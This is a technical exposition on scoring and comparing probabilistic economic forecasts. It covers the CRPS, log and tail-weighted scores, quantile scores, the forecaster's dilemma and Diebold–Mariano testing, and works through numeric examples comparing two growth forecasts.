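The derivation uses the fact that the distance between two numbers a and b is the integral over x of (1{a ≤ x} − 1{b ≤ x})², since the integrand is 1 between them and 0 elsewhere. If I denotes 1{y ≤ x}, taking expectations turns the first term into the integral of F − 2FI + I and the second into the integral of F − F². Their difference is the integral of F² − 2FI + I, and this integrand equals (F − I)² because I² = I.

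The first term is the average distance between forecast and outcome. The second subtracts an amount that increases with the forecast's spread, and without it the score would be improper. A point forecast m has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error, |m − y|. If growth is 2.5 percent, a point forecast of 2 percent scores 0.5. An evaluator can therefore compare point and density forecasts on the same scale.

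For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. Then

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. When growth is 2.5 percent, A scores 0.331 and B scores 0.517. When growth is −1 percent, the scores are 2.437 and 1.989. The narrower forecast does better in the ordinary year and worse in the recession.

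### Simulated forecasts

Many forecasting models produce thousands of simulated values instead of a formula. The evaluator can replace both expectations in the distance form with averages over the m draws:

(1/m) Σ |x(i) − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |x(i) − x(j)|.

This is exactly the CRPS of the draws' empirical distribution. Krüger and colleagues show that for models estimated by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces dependent draws, the result approaches the CRPS of the model's true forecast distribution under minimal assumptions.

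With few draws, the estimate is biased. The double sum includes m pairs in which a draw is paired with itself, at distance zero, so the credit for spread is on average only (m − 1)/m of its correct value. For ten draws from forecast A, this adds 0.056 to an expected score of 0.564. The bias also favours overconfident forecasts, because it adds less to the score of a narrower forecast. If A is correct and a forecaster can issue only ten draws from a normal distribution, the best expected score comes from a standard deviation of 0.83 instead of 1. With 50 draws, the best standard deviation is 0.96.

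Dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m² removes the bias if the draws are independent. Weather forecasters often adjust each simulation in a set relative to the set's average, which makes the simulations depend on one another. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows that choosing this adjustment to minimise the bias-corrected score makes a reliable forecast too wide. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a global weather model, uses the uncorrected score because the model's simulations are not independent, and notes that the two versions differ little with about 50 simulations.

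### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The average CRPS over a record can be split into three parts:

average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To compute miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, the evaluator scores two other sets of forecasts on the same outcomes. In the first set, every forecast is the distribution of all outcomes in the record, and the average score of this constant forecast is the uncertainty. The second set is a recalibrated version of the original forecasts, which ideally replaces each distribution with the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issued it. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the average score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score on average than the constant forecast.

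In the 2007 simulation by Gneiting and his co-authors, the ideal and climatological forecasters both have uniform PITs, but their expected CRPS values are 0.564 and 0.798. Neither is miscalibrated and the uncertainty component is 0.798, so the ideal forecaster's advantage of 0.234 comes entirely from discrimination. Hamill's forecaster scores 0.614. Its errors in opposite directions cancel in the PIT histogram but not in the CRPS, because every wrong distribution raises the expected score above that of the true distribution.

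The CRPS also rewards sharpness. If a forecast is auto-calibrated, its expected excess is zero, so its expected score is ½E|X − X′|, half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. This distance measures spread. Of two auto-calibrated forecasters, the one whose forecasts are narrower on average by this measure has the better expected score.

Recalibration is difficult with real records because a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice. In that case, each recalibrated forecast is just the outcome that followed the original, so it scores zero and the decomposition counts the entire CRPS as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, avoid this by requiring recalibration to preserve order. If one forecast gives a higher probability than another of exceeding each threshold, its recalibrated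 version must not give a lower probability than the other's at any threshold. This ensures that no component is negative, which Hersbach's older decomposition does not guarantee.

Estimates of miscalibration depend on the method used. For one-day-ahead forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, Arnold and colleagues report an average CRPS of 0.75 millimetres and an uncertainty component of 1.21. The miscalibration component is 0.34 with their method but only 0.08 with a modified version of Hersbach's. Their method also works less well when few forecasts can be ordered. Forecasts A and B, for example, cannot be ordered because B puts more probability on both very low and very high growth. In a short record of forecasts with changing spreads, recalibration can again come close to reproducing the outcomes.

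### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. It is also strictly proper. The table gives both scores for A and B, with a severe recession added.

| Growth (percent) | CRPS, A | CRPS, B | Log score, A | Log score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.331 | 0.517 | 1.044 | 1.643 |
| −1 | 2.437 | 1.989 | 5.419 | 2.737 |
| −4 | 5.436 | 4.873 | 18.919 | 6.112 |

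One year of −1 percent growth cancels A's advantage from about four and a half ordinary years under the log score and about two and a half under the CRPS. The contrast is much greater at −4 percent, where B leads by 12.8 on the log score and only 0.56 on the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin (2019) point out in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that, for a normal forecast, the CRPS grows linearly with the size of a large error, while the log score grows with its square. The linear parts cancel in the difference between the two forecasts' CRPS, so B's lead never exceeds 0.564, however bad the recession. The log score grows more slowly for forecasts with heavier tails, and only linearly for a Laplace distribution.

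A few quarters can determine which model has the better cumulative log score. In *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025) compared a US forecasting model with a restricted version of it. For output, the full model's cumulative log-score gain was 9.8 over the Great Inflation and 1,108 over the Covid-19 period, where the gain averaged 222 per quarter.

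The log score also ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to the outcome. Suppose two forecasters each put half their probability in the same narrow band around −1 percent. The first puts the remaining half around 0 and the second puts it around 5. If growth is −1 percent, they have the same log score, but the first has a CRPS of about 0.25 and the second about 1.5. Supporters of the log score think this is right, because they care about the density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Supporters of the CRPS want to reward near misses. Krüger and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two properties is "ultimately subjective".

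The log score has other advantages. It is the forecast counterpart of the likelihood that statisticians use to estimate models, and it penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. Issuing A when B is correct worsens the expected score by 0.81, while the reverse mistake worsens it by 0.32. A risk manager may well prefer this asymmetry to the CRPS's equal penalties.

The CRPS is more practical than the log score because it needs no density, so it can score point forecasts and simulated values directly. To compute a log score from draws, the evaluator must first estimate a density. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), which describes a software package, warns that the result can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when the outcome lies in the tail. This is a serious weakness for evaluating tail risk. If the model's structure is known, averaging its densities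 over the simulated parameter values is more reliable than smoothing the draws. The log score is also infinite if the forecast density at the outcome is zero.

### Averaging over horizons

If every forecast and outcome doubles, the CRPS doubles too, while differences between log scores stay the same. An average CRPS therefore gives more weight to situations with more uncertainty. Bolin and Wallin illustrate this with two normal variables whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. The average CRPS responds mainly to relative errors in forecasting the second, so a model that forecasts the second better can get the better average score despite forecasting the first much worse. The log score gives the two equal weight. They also simulated 500 series of 600 observations with changing volatility, and the CRPS picked the true model less often than the log score did.

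An average CRPS over several horizons mostly reflects the longer ones, where scores are larger. If quarterly growth shocks are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect forecast of cumulative growth has an expected CRPS of 0.28 at one quarter, 0.56 at four and 0.80 at eight. Suppose one model scores 0.30 at one quarter and 0.85 at eight, and a new model is 5 percent better at one quarter and 3 percent worse at eight. The new model's score is 0.015 lower at one quarter but 0.026 higher at eight, so its average is worse despite the larger percentage gain. The problem is smaller for forecasts of growth in a single future quarter, because their uncertainty levels off as the horizon lengthens.

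The simplest solution is to report each horizon separately. Evaluators who want one number often divide each model's score by a benchmark's score at the same horizon and average the ratios. Bolin and Wallin caution that such skill scores are generally improper, because the benchmark's score also depends on the outcomes. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance for each horizon keeps the score proper. Bolin and Wallin propose another proper alternative, the scaled CRPS:

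E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The scaled CRPS measures errors relative to the forecast's own spread, and its logarithmic term prevents forecasters from gaining by exaggerating that spread. It cannot score point forecasts, because their spread is zero. It also gives equal weight to errors that are equally large relative to the uncertainty, which is not always desirable. Of two such errors, a finance ministry may care more about one of a percentage point over two years than about a smaller one next quarter.

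### Errors in the far tail

The formula for the expected excess also shows the main weakness of the CRPS for judging tail risk. Far in the lower tail, F and G are both close to zero, so their difference is small, and squaring it makes it smaller still. Suppose growth follows A in 98 percent of years, but in the other 2 percent, which are crisis years, it is normally distributed with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who always issues A understates the probability of growth below −2 percent by a factor of about 600, yet the expected excess is only 0.002 of a total score of 0.66. If there were no crises, getting the mean wrong by 0.08 percentage points would raise the expected score by as much.

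The log score is more sensitive to this mistake. Its expected excess is 0.26, about a third of its penalty for issuing A when B is correct, whereas for the CRPS the fraction is about one-fiftieth. However, almost all of the 0.26 comes from the crisis years, and a record of a few decades may not contain one.

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*. For any true distribution, a forecast with a fundamentally different tail can have an expected CRPS arbitrarily close to the best possible. Such a forecast can match the true distribution until far into the tail and differ only beyond that point.

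They also give a formula for Pareto distributions, which have heavy upper tails. In one of their cases, one outcome in a thousand exceeds 10, and the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.585. A forecast that puts this one-in-a-thousand level at about 30 has an expected CRPS of 0.794, and one that puts it at 2.3 has 0.791. Both score worse than the correct forecast, but the CRPS hardly distinguishes a large overstatement of extreme risk from a large understatement.

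The CRPS is also an integral of quantile scores over all levels, so an evaluator can give more weight to the levels in the tail. The evaluator can also restrict the integral over x to extreme values, as *Beyond the record* (2026) does for record-breaking weather. Such weighting makes tail errors count for more, but the proof by Taillardat and colleagues also applies to versions that weight the integral over x.

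## Scoring the lower tail: QS(10%) and the quantile-weighted CRPS

An evaluator who cares mainly about bad outcomes can score a single low quantile instead of the whole distribution. If q is the forecast's quantile at level α and y is the outcome, the quantile score is

QS(α) = (1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y).

At the 10 percent level, the penalty is 0.1 for each percentage point the outcome lies above the quantile and 0.9 for each point it lies below.

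These unequal costs make the true quantile the best report. Suppose the outcome has a continuous distribution function G, and the forecaster raises q slightly. With probability G(q) the outcome lies below q, and the score rises at the rate 1 − α. With probability 1 − G(q) it lies above, and the score falls at the rate α. The expected score therefore changes at the rate

(1 − α)G(q) − α(1 − G(q)) = G(q) − α.

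This slope is negative below the true quantile and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest where G(q) = α. Integrating the slope from the true quantile q* to the reported q gives the expected excess, ∫ (G(x) − α) dx. If A is correct, reporting a 10% quantile one point too high raises the expected score by 0.127, and reporting it one point too low raises the expected score by 0.057.

The 10% quantiles of forecasts A and B are 0.718 and −0.563. If growth is 2.5 percent, A scores 0.178 and B scores 0.306. If growth is −1 percent, A scores 1.547 and B scores 0.393. One such recession cancels the advantage A gains over nine ordinary years, compared with about two and a half years under the CRPS.

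The size of the recession hardly matters for this comparison. Whenever growth is below −0.563 percent, whether it is −1 or −10, B leads by 1.153, which is nine-tenths of the distance between the two quantiles. Whenever growth exceeds 0.718 percent, A leads by a tenth of that distance, 0.128.

Tail scores tend to show larger percentage differences than the CRPS when two forecasts differ in spread. Mogliani and Odendahl give an example with a monthly series whose autoregressive coefficient is 0.6. A forecaster who ignores the dependence between months gets the mean of 12-month growth right but reports only 55 percent of the correct standard deviation. Allowing for the dependence improves the CRPS by about 7 percent and the tail scores by 15 to 18 percent. Part of the contrast arises because the tail scores are smaller than the CRPS, so the same absolute change is a larger percentage. If B is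 correct, issuing A raises the expected CRPS by 8 percent and the expected QS(10%) by 26 percent, but the absolute increases are almost the same, at 0.092 and 0.093.

### From one quantile to all of them

The CRPS is twice the integral of the quantile scores over all levels. To see this, split the CRPS at the outcome. Below y it integrates F(x)², which equals 2∫ α dα over levels from 0 to F(x). A level α is in that range when x is at or above the forecast's α quantile, q(α), so for each α the relevant values of x run from q(α) to y. Changing the order of integration gives

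2∫ α(y − q(α)) dα

over the levels whose quantiles lie below y. Above the outcome, the CRPS integrates (1 − F(x))², and the same steps give

2∫ (1 − α)(q(α) − y) dα

over the levels whose quantiles lie above y. Both integrands are quantile scores, so

CRPS(F, y) = 2∫ QS(α) dα,

with α running from 0 to 1.

An evaluator can now give some levels more weight than others. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed the quantile-weighted CRPS,

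QW-CRPS(F, y) = 2∫ v(α) QS(α) dα.

The weight v(α) is (1 − α)² for the left tail, (2α − 1)² for both tails and α(1 − α) for the centre. The table shows how the choice of weight affects A and B. A has the advantage in years with 2.5 percent growth, and the last column gives the number of such years needed to offset one year of −1 percent growth.

| Score | A, growth 2.5 | B, growth 2.5 | A, growth −1 | B, growth −1 | Years cancelled |
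|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QS(10%) | 0.178 | 0.306 | 1.547 | 0.393 | 9.0 |
| QW-CRPS, left tail | 0.138 | 0.207 | 0.986 | 0.584 | 5.8 |
| QW-CRPS, both tails | 0.078 | 0.152 | 0.635 | 0.377 | 3.5 |
| CRPS | 0.331 | 0.517 | 2.437 | 1.989 | 2.4 |
| QW-CRPS, centre | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.450 | 0.403 | 1.7 |

The left-tail weights extend well beyond the tail, with a weight of 0.81 at the 10 percent level and 0.25 at the median. If A is correct, levels up to 10 percent contribute 3.5 percent of its expected CRPS and about 10 percent of its expected left-tail score. Most of the left-tail score therefore depends on how well the forecast describes moderately weak or ordinary growth. Evaluators often replace the integral with a sum over levels such as 5, 10, …, 95 percent, which leaves out the most extreme quantiles.

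### Weights on outcomes instead of probabilities

Threshold weighting stresses a range of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

and an evaluator interested in recessions can set w(x) to 1 for growth at or below zero and to 0 above it. The documentation page scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules* describes an equivalent calculation, which is to transform the forecast and the outcome and then compute the ordinary CRPS. Here the transformation replaces every positive value by zero. All years of positive growth then count as the same outcome, but the forecast's probability of a recession still affects the score.

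With this weight, A scores 0.0001 and B scores 0.014 in every year of positive growth. If growth is −1 percent, A scores 0.984 and B scores 0.798, so B's advantage in one such year offsets A's advantage in about 13 years of positive growth.

When the forecast distribution moves, a quantile weight moves with it, but a threshold weight stays on the same range of outcomes. In a calm year, A's 10% quantile is growth of 0.718 percent, which is weak but not a recession. QS(10%) evaluates the forecast at that point, while a threshold score with a cut-off at zero hardly does. If the forecast mean falls to −1 percent, most of the distribution lies below zero and the threshold score evaluates most of it, but QS(10%) still evaluates only the 10% quantile. A threshold suits a government that suspends its budget rules when growth turns negative, whereas a quantile suits a bank that must hold enough capital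 to cover its losses with a given probability.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Computing an ordinary score using only the years in which a disaster happened rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster issues N(μ, 2/3), and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the mean every time. Over 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster has an average CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. When only outcomes above 1.64 count, which are the highest 5 percent, the extremist has the better (lower) average, 0.79 against 0.96 for the perfect forecaster.

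Very high outcomes are usually due in large part to unforeseeable noise. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean is on average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is on average 3.17, only 1.17 too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. On those days, even calibrated forecasts of demand look too low.

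Lerch and his co-authors found the same reversal in forecasts of US growth from 1985 to 2011. Four quarters ahead, an autoregression whose parameters and volatility changed over time had an average CRPS of 0.329, compared with 0.359 for a version in which both were constant. In the quarters with growth below 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the total, the constant version had the better average, 0.870 compared with 0.970. The more flexible model was again better on the threshold-weighted CRPS with all its weight on growth up to 0.1 percent, scoring 0.062 compared with 0.068.

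Selecting disasters amounts to multiplying each score by a weight that depends on the outcome, w(y)S(F, y), where w is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes that the outcome has density g then expects a score of

∫ w(y)g(y)S(F, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score when the outcome has density w(y)g(y)/∫ w(x)g(x) dx. Since S is proper, reporting that density gives the best expected score, and it differs from g. A forecaster who believes A and knows that only years of negative growth will be scored does best by reporting A truncated to values below zero. That report gives a recession a probability of 100 percent, although the forecaster believes the probability is 2.3 percent.

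Weighted versions of the CRPS avoid this problem because the evaluator fixes the weights in advance as a function of the threshold x or the level α, and years without a disaster still count. At each threshold, the squared gap is a proper score for the probability that growth is at or below that value, and a sum of proper scores with fixed, non-negative weights is also proper. An evaluator can also safely select occasions by the forecast, such as all the quarters in which a forecaster put the probability of recession above 20 percent, because a forecaster can be calibrated on those occasions without knowing the outcomes.

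### Likelihood scores for the tail

The logarithmic score needs a different correction, since it uses the forecast density only at the outcome. Earlier researchers had multiplied it by an outcome weight. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, point out that this favours forecasts with more probability in the chosen region, and propose two alternatives. For a region at or below r, the conditional likelihood score is

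−log(f(y)/F(r)) if y ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

The censored likelihood score is

−log f(y) if y ≤ r, and −log(1 − F(r)) otherwise.

The censored score treats all outcomes above r as one event and scores the probability the forecaster gave to it. With r = 0, A scores 0.023 and B scores 0.173 in any year of positive growth. When growth is −1 percent, they receive their ordinary log scores, 5.419 and 2.737, so B's advantage in one such year offsets A's advantage in about 18 years of positive growth.

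The conditional score leaves out years of positive growth, but dividing by F(r) prevents a forecaster from gaining by exaggerating the risk of recession. However, the score also does not depend on the probability the forecaster gives to recession. A forecaster who doubled A's density at every value below zero would get the same conditional score as A every year, but a different censored score.

De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend censoring to other scores by merging everything outside the region into one outcome before applying the original score. The resulting score ignores how a forecast distributes probability outside the region, and its expected value is worse for a forecast that is wrong inside the region than for one that is correct there. For a single tail, censoring the CRPS gives the threshold-weighted CRPS. For a central range,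 such as inflation between 1 and 3 percent, the censored and threshold-weighted scores differ because the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how the forecast splits the remaining probability between low and high inflation.

### The shape below the quantile

QS(10%) evaluates a forecast only at its 10% quantile, not further into the tail. If a forecaster took A and moved its worst 9 percent to growth of −10 percent, the 10% quantile would remain at 0.718 and QS(10%) would be the same as A's in every year. A QW-CRPS would reflect the change, as would a score for expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst tenth of cases. Expected shortfall is 0.245 under A and −1.51 under B. No score can evaluate expected shortfall alone, but some can evaluate it together with the quantile.

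Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper score, a forecast can have the wrong kind of tail and still come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. Let G be the true distribution, F a distribution with a heavier tail, and M a mixture with weight λ on F and 1 − λ on G. However small λ is, far enough out the tail of M is as heavy as F's, apart from a constant factor.

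Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of forecast P when Q is correct. The proof uses propriety twice. If M is correct, M scores at least as well as G, so

λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, G) ≤ λS(G, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G).

If F is correct, M cannot beat F, so S(M, F) ≥ S(F, F). Combining the two gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)],

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does.

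For example, suppose A is correct and M is a mixture of 99 percent A and 1 percent B. The bound on the expected excess CRPS is 0.0009, and the actual excess is 0.000009. But the probability of growth below −4 percent is nearly 14,000 times as high under M as under A. The theorem extends a result by Taillardat et al. to all proper scores, including QW-CRPS and censored likelihood scores.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the theorem and proposes checking tail calibration instead, which few economic records are long enough to allow.

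Users of tail scores can reply that they rarely need to know how a distribution behaves in the limit. A 10% quantile is well within the range of observed data, and any report that differs from the true quantile has a worse expected score if the outcome's density is positive at that quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb partly agree, describing high quantiles and expected shortfall as less extreme properties that scores can assess better. Their theorem is therefore a stronger objection to claims about once-a-century recessions than to the use of QS(10%) for growth-at-risk.

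### Choice of level and Murphy diagrams

Which of two forecasts scores better can depend on the quantile level. In the earlier crisis example, growth follows A except in the 2 percent of years with a crisis, when it averages −4 percent. A's expected quantile score is better than B's by 0.058 at the 10 percent level and by 0.029 at the 5 percent level. At the 1 percent level, B's score is better by 0.026, because its quantile of −2.7 is closer than A's −0.3 to the true quantile of −4.0. A study that reported only QS(10%) would favour A, which assigns almost no probability to a severe crisis. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend graphing the score's components to show where each forecast does better.

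Even at a fixed level, scores other than QS(α) are suitable for judging the quantile. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that all of them are weighted combinations of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. At the 10 percent level, the elementary score is 0.9 if the outcome is below θ and the forecast quantile is above it, 0.1 if the outcome is above θ and the forecast quantile is below it, and 0 if both are on the same side of θ.

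The elementary score at threshold θ corresponds to the decision of a user who takes precautions when the forecast quantile is below θ. The user's loss from an unexpected fall below θ is nine times the loss from unnecessary precautions. QS(10%) gives every θ equal weight. A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against θ. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast does at least as well over the evaluation sample under every consistent score for the quantile. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter to the user.

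In the crisis example, the true 10% quantile is 0.606. A and B lead to different decisions only for thresholds between −0.563 and 0.718. Within that range, B has the better expected score above 0.606 and A has the better one below it. The expected score curves therefore cross, but a user would prefer B only if they cared almost exclusively about growth between 0.606 and 0.718 percent. A Murphy diagram for the 10% quantile doesn't evaluate the 1% quantile, so users still need to examine several levels.

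### Asymmetric scores

Weighting a region does not make errors in one direction count more than errors in the other. Because the CRPS squares gaps in probability, stating a 5 percent risk of recession when the true risk is 10 percent receives the same penalty as stating 15 percent, and threshold weights multiply both penalties equally. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2022), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, argue that policymakers often fear one of these mistakes more. Their example is an official who worries more about overly optimistic employment forecasts than about overly pessimistic ones.

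Their asymmetric continuous probability score (ACPS) also integrates over thresholds, but it first divides the squared error at each threshold by c² where the forecast probability is at most c, and by (1 − c)² where it is higher. The evaluator chooses c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1 and a true recession probability of 10 percent, the penalty at that threshold is 0.25 for a forecast of 5 percent and 0.003 for a forecast of 15 percent, a ratio of 81. With c = 0.5 the two penalties are equal.

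The ACPS is strictly proper for every c, so the true distribution remains the best report and c affects only the comparison of wrong forecasts. A particular value of c is hard to justify, since even a moderate-looking choice can imply extreme preferences. QS(10%) already has a milder asymmetry. In the earlier calculation, the penalty for overstating the quantile by one point was a little more than twice the penalty for understating it by the same amount.

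### Whether to ignore the other outcomes

Lerch and colleagues also doubt that tail scores make it easier to tell which forecast is better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if one of two forecasts is entirely correct, the most powerful test between them uses the likelihoods of all the outcomes, which amounts to comparing unweighted log scores. A tail score discards some of the information this test uses.

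When a record contains few disasters, a threshold score can also favour the wrong forecast because that forecast has a lighter tail. With the cut-off at zero, A scores better than B in every year of positive growth. If B is correct and years are independent, 18 percent of ten-year records contain no recession, and A scores better in all of them.

De Punder and colleagues reply that the lemma requires a complete distribution under each hypothesis, whereas an evaluator who cares only about recessions may want to compare two descriptions of growth below zero and leave the rest unspecified. They prove that a test based on censored likelihoods is the most powerful for that comparison. A test based on conditional likelihoods falls short of this because it discards the probability that growth is below zero. An unweighted score may even rank the forecast that is worse in the tail first, if it is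 sufficiently better elsewhere.

Both optimality results assume that one forecast is exactly right, at least within the region. Economic models are usually all wrong to some degree, and de Punder and his co-authors acknowledge that there is then generally no most powerful test. The evaluator therefore has to choose a score based on which errors matter to the user. A tail score is easiest to defend when the evaluator chose the level or threshold before seeing the results.

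## Testing a score difference, and why exceedances are what count

One of two forecasts will almost always have the better average score, even if they are equally good. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which survey forecasts of US inflation have a mean squared error of 1.80 and forecasts extracted from inflation-indexed bonds have 1.92. The survey forecasters may be better, or they may have been lucky. The standard way to judge this is a test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

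### The Diebold–Mariano test

The evaluator first computes the score difference for each outcome,

d(t) = S(A, y(t)) − S(B, y(t)),

which is negative when A does better. The next steps are to average these differences, estimate the standard error of the average, and divide one by the other:

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/n),

where ω̂² is the estimated long-run variance of the differences and n is their number. If the forecasts have equal expected scores, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the evaluator rejects equality at the 5 percent level when DM is beyond ±1.96. For example, suppose 60 CRPS differences average −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Without autocorrelation the standard error is 0.032 and DM is −1.55. If autocorrelation doubles the long-run variance, DM shrinks to −1.10.

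The test takes the forecasts as given, so it works for surveys, market prices and expert judgement as well as for models, and it works with any score. Diebold stresses that it assumes only that the score differences are covariance stationary. Their mean and variance must stay constant, and the covariance between two of them must depend only on how far apart they are. This is more plausible for the differences than for the scores themselves, because the effect of a shock that spoils both forecasts partly cancels out. An evaluator can check the assumption by plotting the differences.

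The mean score difference can change over time, for example if one forecast is better before a financial crisis and the other is better afterwards. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the estimated long-run variance then grows without limit. In large samples, the test therefore almost never rejects a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy, and it can lose power against a false one.

### Forecasting methods with estimated parameters

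Researchers often use the test to choose between econometric models, which Diebold regards as a misuse. Holding back part of the data to imitate real forecasting discards information, and criteria that use the full sample generally distinguish better between models. But the best model does not necessarily produce the best forecasts.

Suppose a variable has mean μ and variance 1. A small model sets μ to zero, and a larger one estimates it from the last 20 observations. If μ is 0.1, the small model is wrong and its expected squared error is 1.01. The larger model is correct, but estimation error raises its expected squared error to 1.05. With unlimited data for estimation, the larger model's expected squared error would be 1, lower than the small model's.

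Earlier tests, following Kenneth West's 1996 work, compare models at the parameter values that estimation would reach with unlimited data, so they tend to select the larger model here. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) compares forecasts made with the estimated parameters, which favours the smaller model. It evaluates the forecasting method, which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of data, so a result for a 20-observation window need not hold for a 40-observation window.

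In their theory, the number of forecasts grows but the estimation window stays bounded, so estimation error never disappears. This solves a problem with nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. If μ is really zero, the two models above make identical forecasts at the true parameter values, so the score difference has no variance and the usual theory doesn't apply. With a 20-observation window, estimation error keeps the forecasts different. But the theory excludes estimation windows that expand without limit, which many forecasters use.

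Giacomini and White also ask whether anything known at the time of the forecast predicts which method will do better. Their hypothesis is

E[d(t + h) | information at t] = 0.

To test it, the evaluator chooses a few variables x(t) known at that time, such as a constant and an indicator of recession, and checks whether the average of x(t)d(t + h) is zero. With Z̄ for that average and Ω̂ for the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the products, the statistic is

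n × Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄,

which has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. With a constant alone it is the square of a Diebold–Mariano statistic. After a rejection, the evaluator can regress past score differences on x(t) and pick the method with the better predicted score for the next period.

The conditional hypothesis is very hard to satisfy, much harder than the hypothesis that the difference is zero on average. For two point forecasts f and g of an outcome y, the difference in squared errors is (g − f)(2y − f − g). Its expected value is zero only if the forecasts are equal or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Giacomini and White (2003) derived this condition in an earlier version of their paper and used it to simulate data. Estimation error changes both forecasts every period, so for the hypothesis to hold, the expected outcome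 would have to move with their midpoint. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis cannot hold under rolling estimation, and that for many common processes it fails even without estimation. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs a case in which it does hold, mainly to show how unlikely that is. A rejection by itself is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to know which variables predicted the difference.

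### Corrections for short records

The normal critical value of 1.96 is too low for short records because it ignores the error in the estimated standard error. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed the best-known correction in 1997. They multiply DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

and use critical values from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor offsets a downward bias in the variance estimate, which arises because the evaluator measures autocovariances around the sample average instead of the true mean. With 60 forecasts at a horizon of four, the factor is 0.94 and the critical value is 2.00, so the original statistic has to exceed 2.13. With 14 forecasts one period ahead, it has to exceed 2.24.

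Fixed-smoothing methods use larger critical values because they account for the randomness in the long-run variance estimate. Conventional theory assumes that this estimate becomes exact as the record grows. Coroneo and Iacone (2020) showed that fixed-smoothing methods could remove the small-sample distortion in comparisons of point forecasts. *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2023) applies two versions to density forecasts.

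One version, fixed-b, uses a Newey–West estimate with M lags and treats M as a constant fraction b of the number of forecasts, n. With 60 forecasts and seven lags, the two-sided 5 percent critical value is about 2.31. The other, fixed-m, divides the variation in the score differences into cycles of different lengths and estimates the long-run variance from the m longest cycles. The test statistic has a t-distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and colleagues suggest setting m to the cube root of n, rounded down. For 60 forecasts, this gives three cycles, six degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.45. Using fewer cycles or more lags improves the test's size but reduces its power.

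### Several horizons at once

A study that compares two forecasts at eight horizons runs eight tests. If the tests were independent and the forecasts equally good, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5 percent level would be 34 percent. Tests at neighbouring horizons are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. The results can also be hard to interpret, as Quaedvlieg (2021) shows in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* for direct and iterated forecasts of production workers' earnings, 2 to 24 months ahead. Most horizons favoured direct forecasts, but only six of the results were significant, and six others favoured iterated forecasts.

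Quaedvlieg proposes testing all the horizons together and defines a better forecast in two ways. One is average superiority, which means a better weighted average of expected scores over the horizons, so gains at one horizon can offset losses at another. It is assessed with a Diebold–Mariano test on the weighted average of the score differences. The evaluator has to choose the weights. Quaedvlieg mentions weighting each horizon inversely to the variance of its score difference, which keeps the noisiest horizons from dominating.

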